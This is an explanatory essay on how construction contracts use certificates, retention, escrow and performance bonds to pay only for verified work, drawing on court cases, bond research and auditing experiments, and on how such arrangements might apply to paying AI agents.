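# Construction bonds and milestone escrow as a model for paying AI agents only after verified completion

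## How do construction contracts hold payment until work is approved, and how would that apply to an AI agent?

Under payment on verified completion, the party doing the work receives the client's money only after someone has checked the work against terms both sides agreed to beforehand. Building contracts have used versions of this arrangement for more than a century. Designers of payment systems for AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own) now propose similar arrangements, and some have built them.

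If the client pays first, the provider may deliver nothing or something useless, and if the provider works first, the client may refuse to pay. When a building contract doesn't set a time for payment, the provider carries the risk of not being paid, at least in New York. The state's highest court ruled on this in *Stewart v. Newbury* (Crane, 1917), a case about a half-built concrete mill. The builder, Alexander Stewart, had reached the first floor when he sent a bill for $896.35. The clients refused to pay, and work stopped. The parties had not put in writing when payment was due, and the court held that in such a case a builder must substantially finish the work before demanding any payment. Stewart had testified that the custom of the trade was to pay 85 percent each month and keep back 15 percent until the end.

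People who hire AI agents mostly have the opposite problem. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) says the user usually pays the fee up front and then bears whatever goes wrong. That description fits how most software services charge, though the researchers have a remedy to promote. Their proposed payment standard draws on escrow, collateral and underwriting, and some of them work at agent-payments firms.

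### Five instruments

A single building contract may use all five instruments below, which is probably why people confuse them. They differ in who holds the money, who decides when to release it, and what failure they guard against.

A progress payment is a part of the price that falls due while the work is still going on. FAR's *Payments under Fixed-Price Construction Contracts* (2014), a clause in the US government's purchasing rules, provides for monthly payments on federal projects, based on estimates of work that meets the contract's quality standards. Private projects work in much the same way. AIA Contract Documents' *How To Keep Projects Moving with a Clear Construction Payment Process*, a guide from the publisher of the American Institute of Architects' standard forms, describes monthly billing against a priced list of work items as the most common method on commercial jobs. Smaller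 jobs often tie payments to milestones, which are defined stages such as demolition or framing. The client holds the money until each payment falls due, and the client or its architect decides how much work the provider has done. If that judgment is right, the client pays only for work already in place, and the provider finances the work a month or a stage at a time.

A certificate is a written statement by an architect or engineer, the certifier, that makes a payment due. It guards against paying for work that is defective or missing. Under AIA's *General Conditions of the Contract for Construction* (2017), the architect has seven days from the contractor's application to certify the full amount, certify less, or refuse, giving reasons for anything withheld. The architect certifies only that, to the best of their knowledge, the work has reached the point claimed and its quality matches the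 contract. They do not claim to have inspected it exhaustively. A certificate does not count as acceptance of defective work, and the architect may cancel it later if new evidence emerges.

Any such scheme also needs a rule for what happens to the money if the person who should approve or reject the work does neither. Under AIA's conditions, the money stays where it is. If seven days pass without a certificate through no fault of the provider, the provider may give seven more days' notice and then stop work.

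Retention, or retainage in the United States, is a percentage of each payment that the client keeps until completion or the end of a defects period. It guards against a provider who collects most of the price and never returns for the last repairs. The client normally releases the money once the certifier finds the work substantially complete, meaning that the client can use the building for its purpose. New York's statute, *Retention* (New York State Senate), caps retainage at 5 percent and requires release within 30 days of final approval. Federal officials must pay in full when progress is satisfactory and may keep up to 10 percent when it is not. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Progress payments under construction contracts* also says that retainage "should not be used as a substitute for good contract management". Unless a statute or the contract requires it, the client does not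 set this money aside. The client simply owes it, so if the client goes bankrupt, the provider must claim it alongside other creditors.

Escrow addresses that risk by having a third party hold the money until stated conditions are met. It can hold just the retention. Tennessee's statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires this on contracts of $500,000 or more. The retained money goes into a separate interest-bearing account and becomes the provider's property, subject to the client's rights if the provider defaults. Escrow can also hold the money for the whole project. Procore, which sells construction software, describes accounts on lender-financed jobs that release funds after an inspection and a round of approvals, and notes that they also prove the client has the money.

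An escrow agent does not have to judge the work. In the University of Southern Indiana's *Sample Escrow Agreement*, a form for its building projects, the agent pays only when both client and provider have signed a release. Either party can therefore block payment, which makes possible a holdout, where one party refuses to release money or finish work until it gets better terms. Hua and colleagues instead define escrow as custody that ends in payment if delivery is verified and a refund if it is not. That definition depends on someone verifying delivery, which in construction is the certifier's job.

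A performance bond is a promise by a third company, the surety, to complete the work or pay, up to a fixed sum, if the provider defaults. No money is set aside for the individual job. The surety charges a premium, generally 0.5 to 2 percent of the contract price according to a legal guide for transit agencies from National Academies Press, and the provider passes the cost on in its bid. The client declares the default, but the surety investigates before paying anything. Unlike an ordinary insurer, a surety expects few losses. *The Importance of Surety Bonds in Construction*, a brochure from the trade body, the Surety & Fidelity Association of America, explains that the surety closely examines the provider's finances, experience and equipment before issuing a bond. It also notes that the surety may require an indemnity, which lets the surety try to recover from the provider whatever it pays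 out.

### A $1,000,000 building

An invented contract for $1,000,000 has four milestones of $250,000, 5 percent retention and a bond for the full price. The bond premium, at 1 percent, is $10,000. When the certifier approves the first milestone, the client pays $237,500 and holds back $12,500. Later claims use running totals, as on AIA's *Application and Certificate for Payment* (1992). At the second milestone, the provider claims $500,000 of completed work, less $25,000 retention, for a total of $475,000. The client subtracts the $237,500 already paid and pays the remaining $237,500.

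| Party | Position after the second milestone |
|---|---|
| Client | A half-finished building and $525,000 of unpaid price: $25,000 retention, $500,000 for work still to come |
| Provider | $475,000 received and a claim to the $25,000 retention |
| Surety | The $10,000 premium, a promise worth up to $1,000,000, and a right to recover from the provider |
| Certifier | No money; two certificates issued |

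Suppose the provider becomes insolvent the following week. Under AIA's *Performance Bond* (2010), the client must first notify both the provider and the surety that it is considering declaring a default, and either the client or the surety can request a meeting. The client then declares the default, terminates the contract and agrees to put the unpaid balance, here $525,000, towards completion. Many courts have released the surety entirely when the client did not follow this sequence, according to JD Supra's *Don't Pay for Your Performance Bond More than Once*. Once the client has taken these steps, the surety chooses whether to help the original provider finish, complete the job itself, bring in a replacement or settle in cash. It may also deny that it owes anything, in which case the client has to sue.

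Suppose finishing the work costs $700,000, because a new firm has to learn the job, repair some of what it finds and charge for the risk of taking over another firm's work. The client contributes the $525,000 it has not yet paid, and the surety pays the remaining $175,000. The client has then spent $1,000,000 in total, the price it originally agreed to. The surety seeks its $175,000 from the failed provider but may recover little of it.

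Without the bond, the provider would owe the client that $175,000 directly, and a claim against a bankrupt builder is worth about as little to a client as to a surety. Retention absorbed only $25,000 of the $200,000 overrun. Had finishing cost only $500,000, the remaining $25,000 would have gone back to the failed provider. A letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay on the client's demand without investigating fault, would have paid faster than the bond but covered less. According to National Academies Press, these letters typically cover 5 to 10 percent of the price, which here is at most $100,000 and would leave the client $75,000 short.

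By far the largest protection in this example is the $500,000 the client had not yet paid because the work had not been done. That protection depends on the certificates being accurate. If the certifier had passed the second milestone when the completed work was worth only $400,000, the client would have had another $100,000 of building to pay for, and the retention would have covered a quarter of it.

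The bond does not protect the provider against the risk that the client fails to pay. On the day before the third approval, the provider has done nearly $250,000 of new work, at contract prices, and is still waiting for the $25,000 retention. If the client runs out of money that day, only an escrow account holding the project funds would cover both amounts in full.

### A $10,000 database move

The same questions now come up for software. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates each model by the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the figures METR published in November 2026, reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a human expert about a full working week. A client would care about losing the fee for a job that takes a skilled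 person a day or more, and a success rate of one in two makes that loss likely. Agents may do worse on ordinary commercial work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the test tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole than when a program scores it.

So take a company that wants to move its billing records from an old database to a new one. An operator, meaning the person or firm that runs an agent, receives its earnings and answers for its contracts, offers to have its agent do this for $10,000, in four milestones of $2,500:

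1. a written map showing where each field of the old database will go in the new one;
2. a trial move, on a copy of the records;
3. the move of the live records;
4. one complete monthly billing run from the new database, with totals that agree with the old system's.

With 5 percent retention, the amounts are one hundredth of those in the building example. After the second milestone, the company has paid $4,750 and still holds $5,250, including $250 of retention. If the agent fails at that point, another provider can probably use the field map and the trial copy, and the company has $5,250 to spend on finishing the work.

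The roles carry over less neatly than the sums.

| In construction | In the billing job | Obvious holder? |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The company, as client | Yes |
| Contractor | The operator | Yes, if the company knows who that is |
| Contractor's workforce and tools | The agent and the AI model it runs on | Yes, though neither can owe anyone money |
| Drawings and specifications | Acceptance criteria: conditions, fixed in advance, that the work must meet | The company and the operator must write them |
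| Escrow holder | A bank, a payment platform or a program that locks the fee | Yes |
| Architect or engineer as certifier | An evaluator: the person, program or AI model that decides whether to accept the work | No independent one |
| Surety | A company willing to finish the move or pay for it | None |

There are many possible evaluators, but each has a drawback. The company's database staff could do it, but they work for the party that would rather not pay. The operator's tests are biased towards approval. A script that counts records and compares totals favours neither side and will catch a missing customer, but it will miss a discount that the agent attached to the wrong account unless someone included a test for that. A second AI model could check for a wider range of errors, but someone would have to decide how far to trust it.

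The surety's role is harder to fill, partly because the premium would be so small. At the rates builders pay, a bond on this job would earn the surety between $50 and $200, which would have to cover examining the operator's finances and track record. Hua and colleagues instead propose an underwriter that prices the risk of a job, promises compensation for defined failures, and may require collateral, meaning money or assets that the operator locks in advance and forfeits if such a failure occurs. Like a surety, the underwriter assesses the risk beforehand, but it pays compensation and leaves the client to get the job finished, as a bank does under a letter of credit.

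They would also limit underwriting to jobs, such as trading, in which the client hands over money, or authority over money, before anyone can check the result. For other jobs, only the fee would be held in escrow. They put tax filing in this second group, reasoning that the client can lose only the fee, although their paper also lists penalties and audits among the consequences of a wrong return. The billing job would probably be in the second group too. The company hands the agent no money, but it does hand over its live records at the third milestone, and a month of wrong invoices could easily cost it more than the $10,000 in escrow.

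## What does a performance bond do, and does it improve results?

In the building example, the surety collected a $10,000 premium and paid $175,000 to get the job finished. If it recovered nothing from the failed provider, it would need the premiums from another seventeen bonds of the same size to cover the loss. A surety can stay in business only if its customers rarely fail or it gets its money back when they do, which explains most of what it does before and after it issues a bond.

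### From application to claim

A provider usually has to satisfy the surety before it can bid. According to *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts* (Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk, 2003), the surety asks for audited year-end accounts, a cash-flow statement, a business plan, a chart of key staff, a list of completed jobs and letters of recommendation. It then refuses or quotes a premium. National Academies Press compares this assessment to a bank's review of a loan. A large national builder with a long record gets a lower rate than a mid-sized firm with credit problems. Providers add the premium to their bids, so a provider that looks risky to the surety also costs the client more.

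The indemnity usually binds the firm's owners personally as well as the firm, so they can't escape the debt simply by closing the company.

The surety continues to monitor the project after work starts. Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2018), in *Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?*, report that on US federal jobs the surety has a legal right to information about progress and payments, and that the client and provider need its consent to change the contract. If the client declares a default, the surety will normally choose whichever remedy costs it least, then seek reimbursement from the provider and its owners.

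A performance bond is closer to credit than to insurance. A fire insurer expects a certain number of houses to burn, sets its premiums to cover them, and doesn't ask the owners to repay their claims. With a bond, the provider pays the premium to protect the client, and must still repay the surety for the full loss if it fails to do the work. In effect, the surety has agreed to an unsecured loan that the provider draws on only if it fails. Giuffrida and Rovigatti nonetheless class bonding as a line of insurance. Their classification has some merit when the provider is insolvent, because the surety then bears most of the loss itself.

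According to National Academies Press, a client would save nothing measurable by asking for a bond of half the contract price, because underwriters assess each job as if they could lose the full contract amount and charge accordingly. A smaller bond may still attract more bidders.

### Payment on proof or on demand

The bond in the building example pays only if the provider has actually defaulted, and the client may have to prove it. An on-demand bond, like a letter of credit, pays when the client asks, and typically requires only a document asserting a default. The bank doesn't need to check the claim because it already holds the provider's liquid assets as collateral. That collateral also gives it little reason to assess whether the provider is good at building. At the usual fee of 1 percent of the amount covered, a letter of credit for 10 percent of the price of the $1,000,000 building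 would cost about $1,000 a year, while the full bond cost $10,000.

A client may be tempted to call an on-demand bond without good cause. If it is short of cash or disputing the price of extra work, it can threaten to collect $100,000 the next day. If it called the bond, the bank would pay and treat the sum as a loan to the provider, who would have to sue the client to get the money back.

A bond that requires proof creates the opposite risk, that the surety will abuse it by delaying payment. The surety keeps its money while it investigates, and the client, with a half-finished building and mounting costs, is more tempted each month to accept a low settlement. Retention, which needs no third party, favours the client much as an on-demand bond does, though usually for a smaller sum.

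### The federal rule

The United States has required bonds on federal building work since the Heard Act of 1894. Calveras and colleagues describe construction at that time as a trade anybody could enter with no training and very little money. Many firms failed, and most of those that went bankrupt during a public job had been close to bankruptcy before they won it.

The Miller Act, which replaced the Heard Act in 1935, requires two bonds from the contractor: a performance bond, which protects the government, and a payment bond, which protects subcontractors and suppliers. On a private job, unpaid subcontractors can place a claim on the building itself, but they can't do that with public property, as NASBP's *Exempt the Miller Act from periodic threshold increases* (2025), a brief from the trade association of bond sellers, points out.

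The U.S. Code's *Bonds* (2023) still sets the threshold for requiring a performance bond at $100,000. It leaves the amount of the bond to the contracting officer, who typically asks for 100 percent of the contract price. An inflation adjustment raised the working threshold to $150,000 in October 2010, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *28.102-1 General* (2026) shows that figure still in force in March 2026. For contracts between $35,000 and $150,000, the contractor must supply some protection for subcontractors and suppliers, such as a payment bond or an escrow account, but doesn't need a performance bond under the rule.

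NASBP asked Congress in April 2025 to rule out further inflation adjustments to the bond threshold. It warned that each $50,000 increase would leave about 1,700 contracts a year, worth some $300 million, without bonds. But the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a rule issued that August, treats bonds as already exempt from those adjustments by law.

States set their own bond thresholds for their projects. NASBP's *Survey of State Bond Thresholds as of Jan 2024* (2024) lists $100,000 for Alaska, $50,000 for Alabama and $1,000 for highway work in Arkansas.

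### Reckless bids

A client that takes the lowest bid may be choosing the provider with the least to lose. More than 80,000 American contractors went bankrupt between 1990 and 1997, leaving unfinished projects and over $21 billion in liabilities. Calveras and colleagues built a model of how such firms win work.

Every provider in the model faces the same expected cost, c. The actual cost turns out higher by an amount B with probability q, or lower by an amount G with probability 1 − q, and the two cancel out on average. Providers differ only in their assets, A, which the client can't see. A provider with enough assets to absorb the bad outcome bids c. A provider with less bids

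c − G + A × q/(1 − q)

which is always below c. If costs turn out high, this provider declares bankruptcy and loses only A, so it can ignore the rest of the loss when it bids.

In an invented example, a job is equally likely to cost $800,000 or $1,200,000, so its expected cost is $1,000,000. A provider with at least $200,000 in assets bids $1,000,000. One with $100,000 bids $900,000, and one with nothing bids $800,000 and wins. The model uses an auction that pays the winner the second-lowest bid, here $900,000, though an ordinary lowest-price auction gives the same outcome on average. If costs are low, the client pays $900,000. If they are high, the provider disappears and the client pays $1,200,000 to get the job done, plus, say, $100,000 for the disruption. The client therefore pays an average of $1,100,000, whereas the provider with at least $200,000 in assets would have done the job for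 $1,000,000.

More bidders make this worse. If one provider in five is financially weak, the chance that a weak one wins is 49 percent with three bidders and 89 percent with ten. (In reality, extra bidders might also include a more efficient firm, which the model ignores.)

Some European countries tried rejecting bids that fell too far below the average. Calveras and colleagues doubt that this works, because a weak provider can raise its bid just enough to pass. In the example, with a cut-off at 10 percent below the average, the provider with nothing could bid about $815,000 and still win.

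A bond works better because the surety can see the assets. Suppose the client asks for a $400,000 bond, and tying up that much capital costs the surety 1 percent. A surety that only breaks even would charge these fees:

| Provider's assets | Bid without a bond | Surety's fee | Bid with a bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $800,000 | $204,000 | $1,004,000 |
| $100,000 | $900,000 | $104,000 | $1,004,000 |
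| $200,000 or more | $1,000,000 | $4,000 | $1,004,000 |

A bond of at least B/(1 − q), here $400,000, removes the weak providers' advantage and ensures that either the provider or the surety finishes the job. A bond for the full price, the usual American practice, would raise bids by about another $6,000 and add no protection. Calveras and colleagues would therefore set the bond according to the uncertainty of the job, with a smaller one for a local road than for a tunnel between France and England. But a smaller bond may not save money if sureties charge by the contract price regardless of the bond's size.

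Real sureties also mostly charge premiums below 3 percent of the contract price, rather than a fifth. Premiums that low are far too small to cancel out a $200,000 advantage. If sureties keep reckless bidders out, they probably do it mainly by refusing to bond them.

Letters of credit do badly in the model because the bank freezes some of the provider's assets, leaving less to absorb a bad outcome. If the bank freezes $100,000, the provider would need $300,000 rather than $200,000 to be safe.

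The model also assumes that sureties know each provider's assets exactly and that nobody cares about winning future jobs. A provider with a good reputation has more to lose than its money. But builders can easily close and reopen because they can subcontract all their work, and the operator of an AI agent could probably do so even more easily.

### What happened when the threshold moved

Fewer than 1 percent of federal construction contractors default. Giuffrida and Rovigatti note that some people read this as a sign that bonds are an unnecessary expense. It could equally mean that the bonds are working. To find out which, we need to compare similar jobs with and without bonds.

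Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2022), in *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement*, used a change in the bonding threshold to measure the effect of bonds on US federal contracts from 2005 to 2015. They found that bonding improved results on delays by 10.5 percent and on extra costs by 3.7 percent. After subtracting premiums, they estimated savings of about 4 percent of the budget for federal construction projects and 16 percent for mid-size projects.

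Their 2018 paper, an earlier analysis of the same decade with somewhat different estimates, shows how this kind of comparison works. When the threshold rose from $100,000 to $150,000 in October 2010, construction contracts between those amounts no longer needed bonds. The same threshold governed a set of bureaucratic checks, so those contracts lost the checks on the same day. To separate the two effects, Giuffrida and Rovigatti looked at other services, such as maintenance and IT, which had never needed bonds but lost the same checks. The change in results for those services gives the effect of dropping the checks, and subtracting it from the change in construction leaves the effect of dropping the bonds. They used contracts above $150,000, which kept all their requirements, to remove general trends.

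Each contract's score is its planned time or cost divided by the final one, so a 100-day job that took 125 days scores 0.8 on time. In about 98,000 contracts, dropping the bonds lowered the time score by 9 percent and the cost score by 4.2 percent. Dropping the checks raised the scores by 7.2 and 5.3 percent, so for construction the two changes roughly cancelled out. The 2018 paper recommended dropping the checks and keeping the bonds. Federal rules have since moved that way. In October 2025, the FAR Council raised the threshold for simplified purchasing to $350,000, while the bond threshold stayed at $150,000.

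Sureties might improve results by keeping weak firms from winning contracts, or by making the winners work harder. If selection matters, different firms should start winning once bonds are no longer required, and the 2018 paper has some evidence that they did. Among firms new to the $100,000 to $150,000 band after the change, 15 percent had previously won only smaller contracts. In two comparison periods without a change, the shares were 5 and 10 percent.

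The evidence on monitoring is thinner. Only 37 of the 538 firms won contracts in the band both before and after the change, too few to show whether the same firms made less effort once no surety was monitoring them. The 2022 article attributes the effect to both selection and monitoring, and calls its evidence for them suggestive.

The 2018 estimates are also less robust than the headline figures suggest. Without an adjustment for differences between purchasing offices, which is sensible, the effect of bonds is close to zero. When contracts under $100,000 are the comparison group, the effect on cost remains, but the effect on time shrinks enough that chance could explain it. Among contracts that the parties amended, dropping the bonds was associated with average time overruns that were 74 days longer and average cost overruns that were about $68,000 smaller. That cost result is in the opposite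 direction from the main finding.

A harder problem is the method's assumption that dropping the checks helped construction as much as it helped other services. If builders gained less, the subtraction would wrongly count the difference as an effect of the missing bonds.

Results from contracts near a $100,000 or $150,000 threshold are also hard to extend to a $200 million bridge or a $10,000 database migration. The outcomes measured are delays and extra costs, so a building finished on time and on budget with a leaking roof would count as a success. The federal database covers only winning firms, so researchers can't use it to count the firms that never bid because no surety would bond them.

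### Exclusion, worthless bonds and contested claims

A surety that turns away weak firms will also turn away some new ones, since neither can show healthy accounts and a list of finished jobs. According to National Academies Press, the Federal Transit Administration discourages unnecessary bonding partly for this reason, with particular concern for disadvantaged businesses. The 2018 figures on newcomers are about as consistent with this complaint as with the case for screening. Small firms moved up when the bond requirement ended. The newcomers' past scores for time and cost were only about 0.02 lower than those of the firms that dropped out, which is a weak reason to exclude them.

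Defenders of bonds can reply that a letter of credit shuts out even more small firms because it ties up their cash. The federal government also guarantees some bonds for small firms. GSA, the main federal purchasing agency, lists the statute behind these guarantees among those still in place after the 2025 rewrite of the purchasing rules. The guarantees help small firms but move part of the risk from the surety to the taxpayer.

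Bond requirements can also exclude firms from very large jobs. ENR's *Bonds on Big Projects Often Fall Short of Full Contract Value*, a construction trade magazine report, describes states that cut the required bond to a quarter or a third of the project's cost so that enough firms could bid. It cites Indiana's I-69 highway as a case where this backfired. Full bonds are also hard to get when the provider both designs and builds the project, because the surety has no detailed drawings to help it judge the risk. The same difficulty would arise with any work that the client can't specify in advance.

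Even a full bond protects the client only if the surety can pay. Federal agencies accept bonds from companies on a Treasury list, which also limits how large a bond each company may issue. For years they also accepted individuals who pledged their own property, but some of that property was overvalued or didn't exist. Congress has since required individual sureties to pledge government securities. These bonds are safe, but a surety who has to deposit the full amount provides little credit. Private clients have these protections only if they copy them, and must check the surety themselves.

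Clients also complain about sureties that contest claims. Some of this contesting protects providers, who have to reimburse whatever the surety pays. If a surety paid every claim without question, honest providers would have to cover false ones. But a surety can also contest a valid claim to save money, and the favourable averages in Giuffrida and Rovigatti don't rule that out. Because so few contractors default, bonded jobs might still go better on average than unbonded ones even if sureties contested every claim. A client worried about waiting for its money could ask for a small letter of credit alongside the bond, though this would tie up some of the cash the provider needs to do the work.

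## Can an independent inspector be trusted to certify completion?

The client in the building example depended on accurate certificates. An English homeowner named Sutcliffe received two inaccurate ones in 1964. He had signed a £22,368 contract for a house the year before, using the Royal Institute of British Architects' standard form. The work ran late, he complained about its quality, and in June he ordered the builder off the site. His architects certified one payment in May and another on 1 July, and both sums included defective work. The architects knew about the defects but had failed to tell the colleague who did the valuations. The builder sued on the certificates, won, and later went into liquidation. Sutcliffe then sued the architects. In *Sutcliffe v. Thackrah and others* (1974), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, settled what an architect owes the client who pays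 the fee.

### What a certificate decides

Under Sutcliffe's contract, no stage payment fell due until the architects certified it. Once the builder presented a certificate, the client had 14 days to pay. Either side could ask for arbitration straight away if it thought the architects had wrongly refused a certificate or issued one that broke the contract's rules. Most other disputes had to wait until the work ended.

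An interim certificate fixed what the client owed for the time being, but it was not conclusive proof that the work was sound. The final certificate was conclusive, except in cases of fraud, arithmetic errors, and defects that a reasonable inspection would not have revealed. Either side could keep the final certificate from being conclusive by asking for arbitration before the architects issued it, and the builder had another 14 days afterwards. A client who had not asked by the time it was issued lost the right to complain about any defect that a reasonable inspection would have revealed.

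The architects did not deny that they had been careless, but argued that their duty to be fair to both sides made them a kind of arbitrator, and that nobody can sue an arbitrator for negligence. A 1901 appeal ruling supported them, but the House of Lords overruled it. Lord Reid explained that an arbitrator decides an existing dispute on evidence that both sides submit, while an architect valuing a month's work has no dispute to decide, makes his own investigation, and works for only one side. Lord Morris saw no conflict between fairness to the builder and care for the client, since passing work below the contract's standard is unfair to the client and demanding work above it is unfair to the builder. Sutcliffe recovered an agreed £2,000.

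So the certifier owes the client both care and fairness. What it owes the provider is less clear, because the two have no contract and Lord Reid left open whether any duty existed. A provider who thinks a certificate is too low normally takes the client to arbitration, and in 1879 a builder who sued the architect instead lost. An architect therefore faces more legal risk from certifying too much, since the client can sue, than from certifying too little. This gives an architect who fears being sued a reason to certify low. Lord Reid mentioned a similar danger as one possible reason for protecting arbitrators from lawsuits.

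The parties can also agree to make an inspector almost impossible to challenge. In 1871 an English court considered a contract for raisins of "fair average quality in opinion of selling broker". The broker rejected the fruit, and the court held that nobody could sue him for lack of skill, because the buyer and seller had agreed to accept his opinion in a dispute. Such a clause saves the parties from having to define quality in advance, but it leaves the inspector liable only for dishonesty.

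### The wrong brand of pipe

A certifier who finds one wrong part in a finished house has to decide whether the builder has completed the job. The best-known American case on this question is *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*, which New York's highest court decided in 1921. According to Whitney's case notes in *Economics 319*, the builder had built a country house for more than $77,000 and sued for the last $3,483.46. The contract called for pipe made in Reading, Pennsylvania. The owner, Kent, had lived in the house for about nine months before he learned that some of the pipe came from other factories.

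Only the maker's stamp distinguished the brands, and Kent's own architect had inspected the pipe on delivery without noticing it was the wrong brand. By the time anyone noticed, most of the pipe was inside finished walls. The architect told the builder to replace it, the builder refused, and the architect withheld the final certificate.

In *Jacob Youngs, Incorporated v. Kent* (1921), the New York Court of Appeals ruled for the builder by four votes to three. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that Kent could deduct the difference in value between the two brands of pipe, which was little or nothing, but not the cost of tearing open the walls. The dissenting judges thought that Kent was entitled to the pipe he had ordered, whatever his reasons for wanting it. Kent asked for a rehearing, citing a clause in which the builder had promised to replace defective work. The court replied that keeping this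 promise was not a condition of payment when the defect was "trivial and innocent", and that Kent's remedy was damages.

Suppose the provider of the $1,000,000 building has used the wrong pipe, and the client still holds $50,000 of retention. Replacing the pipe would cost $60,000 and add $500 to the building's value. If payment depended on perfect compliance, the provider would have to spend $60,000 to collect $50,000, so it would do better to walk away. The client would then keep both the building and the money. Under the New York rule, the client deducts $500 and pays $49,500. For an ordinary omission, such as a door that costs $800 to hang, the client deducts the cost of finishing the work.

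Building law has a particular reason to avoid all-or-nothing acceptance, because builders can't take their work back. A shop that delivers the wrong pipe can collect it and sell it to someone else, but a builder can't do that once the pipe is inside another person's walls.

The rule does not help a provider who cheats, and the parties can still make exact compliance a condition of payment if they say so clearly. Someone also has to judge whether a departure is trivial by considering the specification's purpose. A program that releases escrow only when every test passes requires exact compliance, the rule that the New York majority rejected.

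Goldberg (2015), in *Rethinking Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*, shows that Cardozo's famous opinion followed from existing law. Goldberg estimates that the doctrine was already about half a century old, and finds it puzzling that neither the majority nor the dissent discussed the missing certificate. New York courts had already allowed a builder who had substantially finished the work to recover payment without a certificate if the architect unreasonably refused to issue one. Standard form contracts now produce much the same result. The AIA's general conditions, for instance, let the client accept work that departs from the specification and reduce the price.

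### Tests that nobody ran

The architects in these two cases were careless at worst, but some inspectors never do the inspection. Nobody can tell the strength of concrete by looking at it, so New York City's building code requires a laboratory to test the recipe beforehand and then crush or bend samples from each pour. Testwell Laboratories did this work for public and private builders. *People v Barone*, a 2012 New York appeal ruling, describes it as the area's preeminent testing laboratory.

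According to the New York Court of Appeals' *People v. Kancharla* (2014), Testwell used a mathematical formula instead of testing concrete recipes in a laboratory, and certified the results as real. It charged $300 or $500 for these reports, when a real set of tests cost about $4,000. Investigators found scores of blank reports that the firm's president, V. Reddy Kancharla, had already signed and sealed. For concrete from actual pours, the firm's software flagged results that were too weak, and a vice-president, Vincent Barone, told staff which numbers to change. Investigators counted several thousand alterations on more than 100 projects.

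A jury convicted Testwell and both executives in 2010. An appeal court threw out the most serious charge, enterprise corruption, but the state's highest court found the evidence did support it. The final sentences were 1⅓ to 4 years each, according to FindLaw's *The People of the State of New York v. Vincent Barone*. Testwell had blamed contract disputes, honest errors and common industry practice, according to NBC New York's *Concrete-Test Co. Guilty in NYC Landmarks Case*. City officials said new tests had found Yankee Stadium and more than 20 other projects safe. The concrete was apparently good enough, but the clients had no grounds for believing that when they accepted it.

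Other laboratories besides Testwell were in trouble. Stallone pleaded guilty to fraud in July 2010. The Manhattan District Attorney's *District Attorney Vance Announces Indictment in Enterprise Corruption Construction Fraud Case* (2011) accused American Standard of keeping close to 3,000 recipe reports that contained no legitimate results. The claims against American Standard were allegations, and criminal cases can't show how common the practice is. Finding that out requires repeating the inspectors' measurements at a whole set of sites.

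Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state requires certain factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their smoke and waste water three times a year and reports to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, which created a conflict of interest despite apparently strict rules. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for false reports.

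Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. As at Testwell, the low price alone should have made people suspicious. Auditors reported legal levels of dust and soot in 93 percent of their readings, but when independent engineers repeated the measurements, 59 percent were over the limit. About 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

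### What happens when someone checks

The same researchers then changed the auditors' incentives for two years at about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. Each of these factories had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically within two weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

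False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms. The improvement was incomplete, since 39 percent of the auditors' dust readings under the new rules still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers' readings at the same factories.

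Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extreme readings account for part of the reduction, and capping them lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

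The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Weaker evidence suggests that checking auditors and rewarding accuracy both helped. Allowing for existing trends, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. And after engineers made unexpected checks on an auditor's readings at factories under the old rules, that auditor's later reports from such factories became more accurate.

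Accuracy pay alone was probably not enough to make auditors do the work. Duflo and colleagues estimate that real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per factory in travel, sampling and laboratory fees. An honest auditor in the top half therefore kept about 26,500 of the 52,500 rupees, while one who made up the numbers without visiting the factory and landed in the bottom quarter kept nearly all of the 35,000. If most auditors did the work, they were probably worried about losing their licence or their place in a scheme that had more applicants than jobs.

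*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested whether people who spend public money steal less when they know an audit is coming. The study followed 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with a grant of typically about $8,800. The government released the money in three parts, of 40, 40 and 20 percent, and a village meeting had to approve the accounts before the second and third. Projects ordinarily had a 4 percent chance of a government audit, but officials in 283 randomly chosen villages learned before construction that an audit was certain.

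To find out how much money had gone missing, Olken's engineers dug ten sample holes in each finished road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. They priced the materials with local suppliers and asked workers what they had earned. Some material is always lost, even in honest construction, so the team built four short test roads to measure the normal loss.

In villages without the promised audit, 27.7 percent of the reported spending on the road had gone missing, although village meetings had approved each release. In the audited villages, the figure was 19.2 percent. The difference for the road alone is borderline statistically significant, and comparing only villages in the same district reduces it from 8.5 percentage points to 4.8. When culverts, retaining walls and other minor works are included, the difference stays close to nine points in every version of the analysis.

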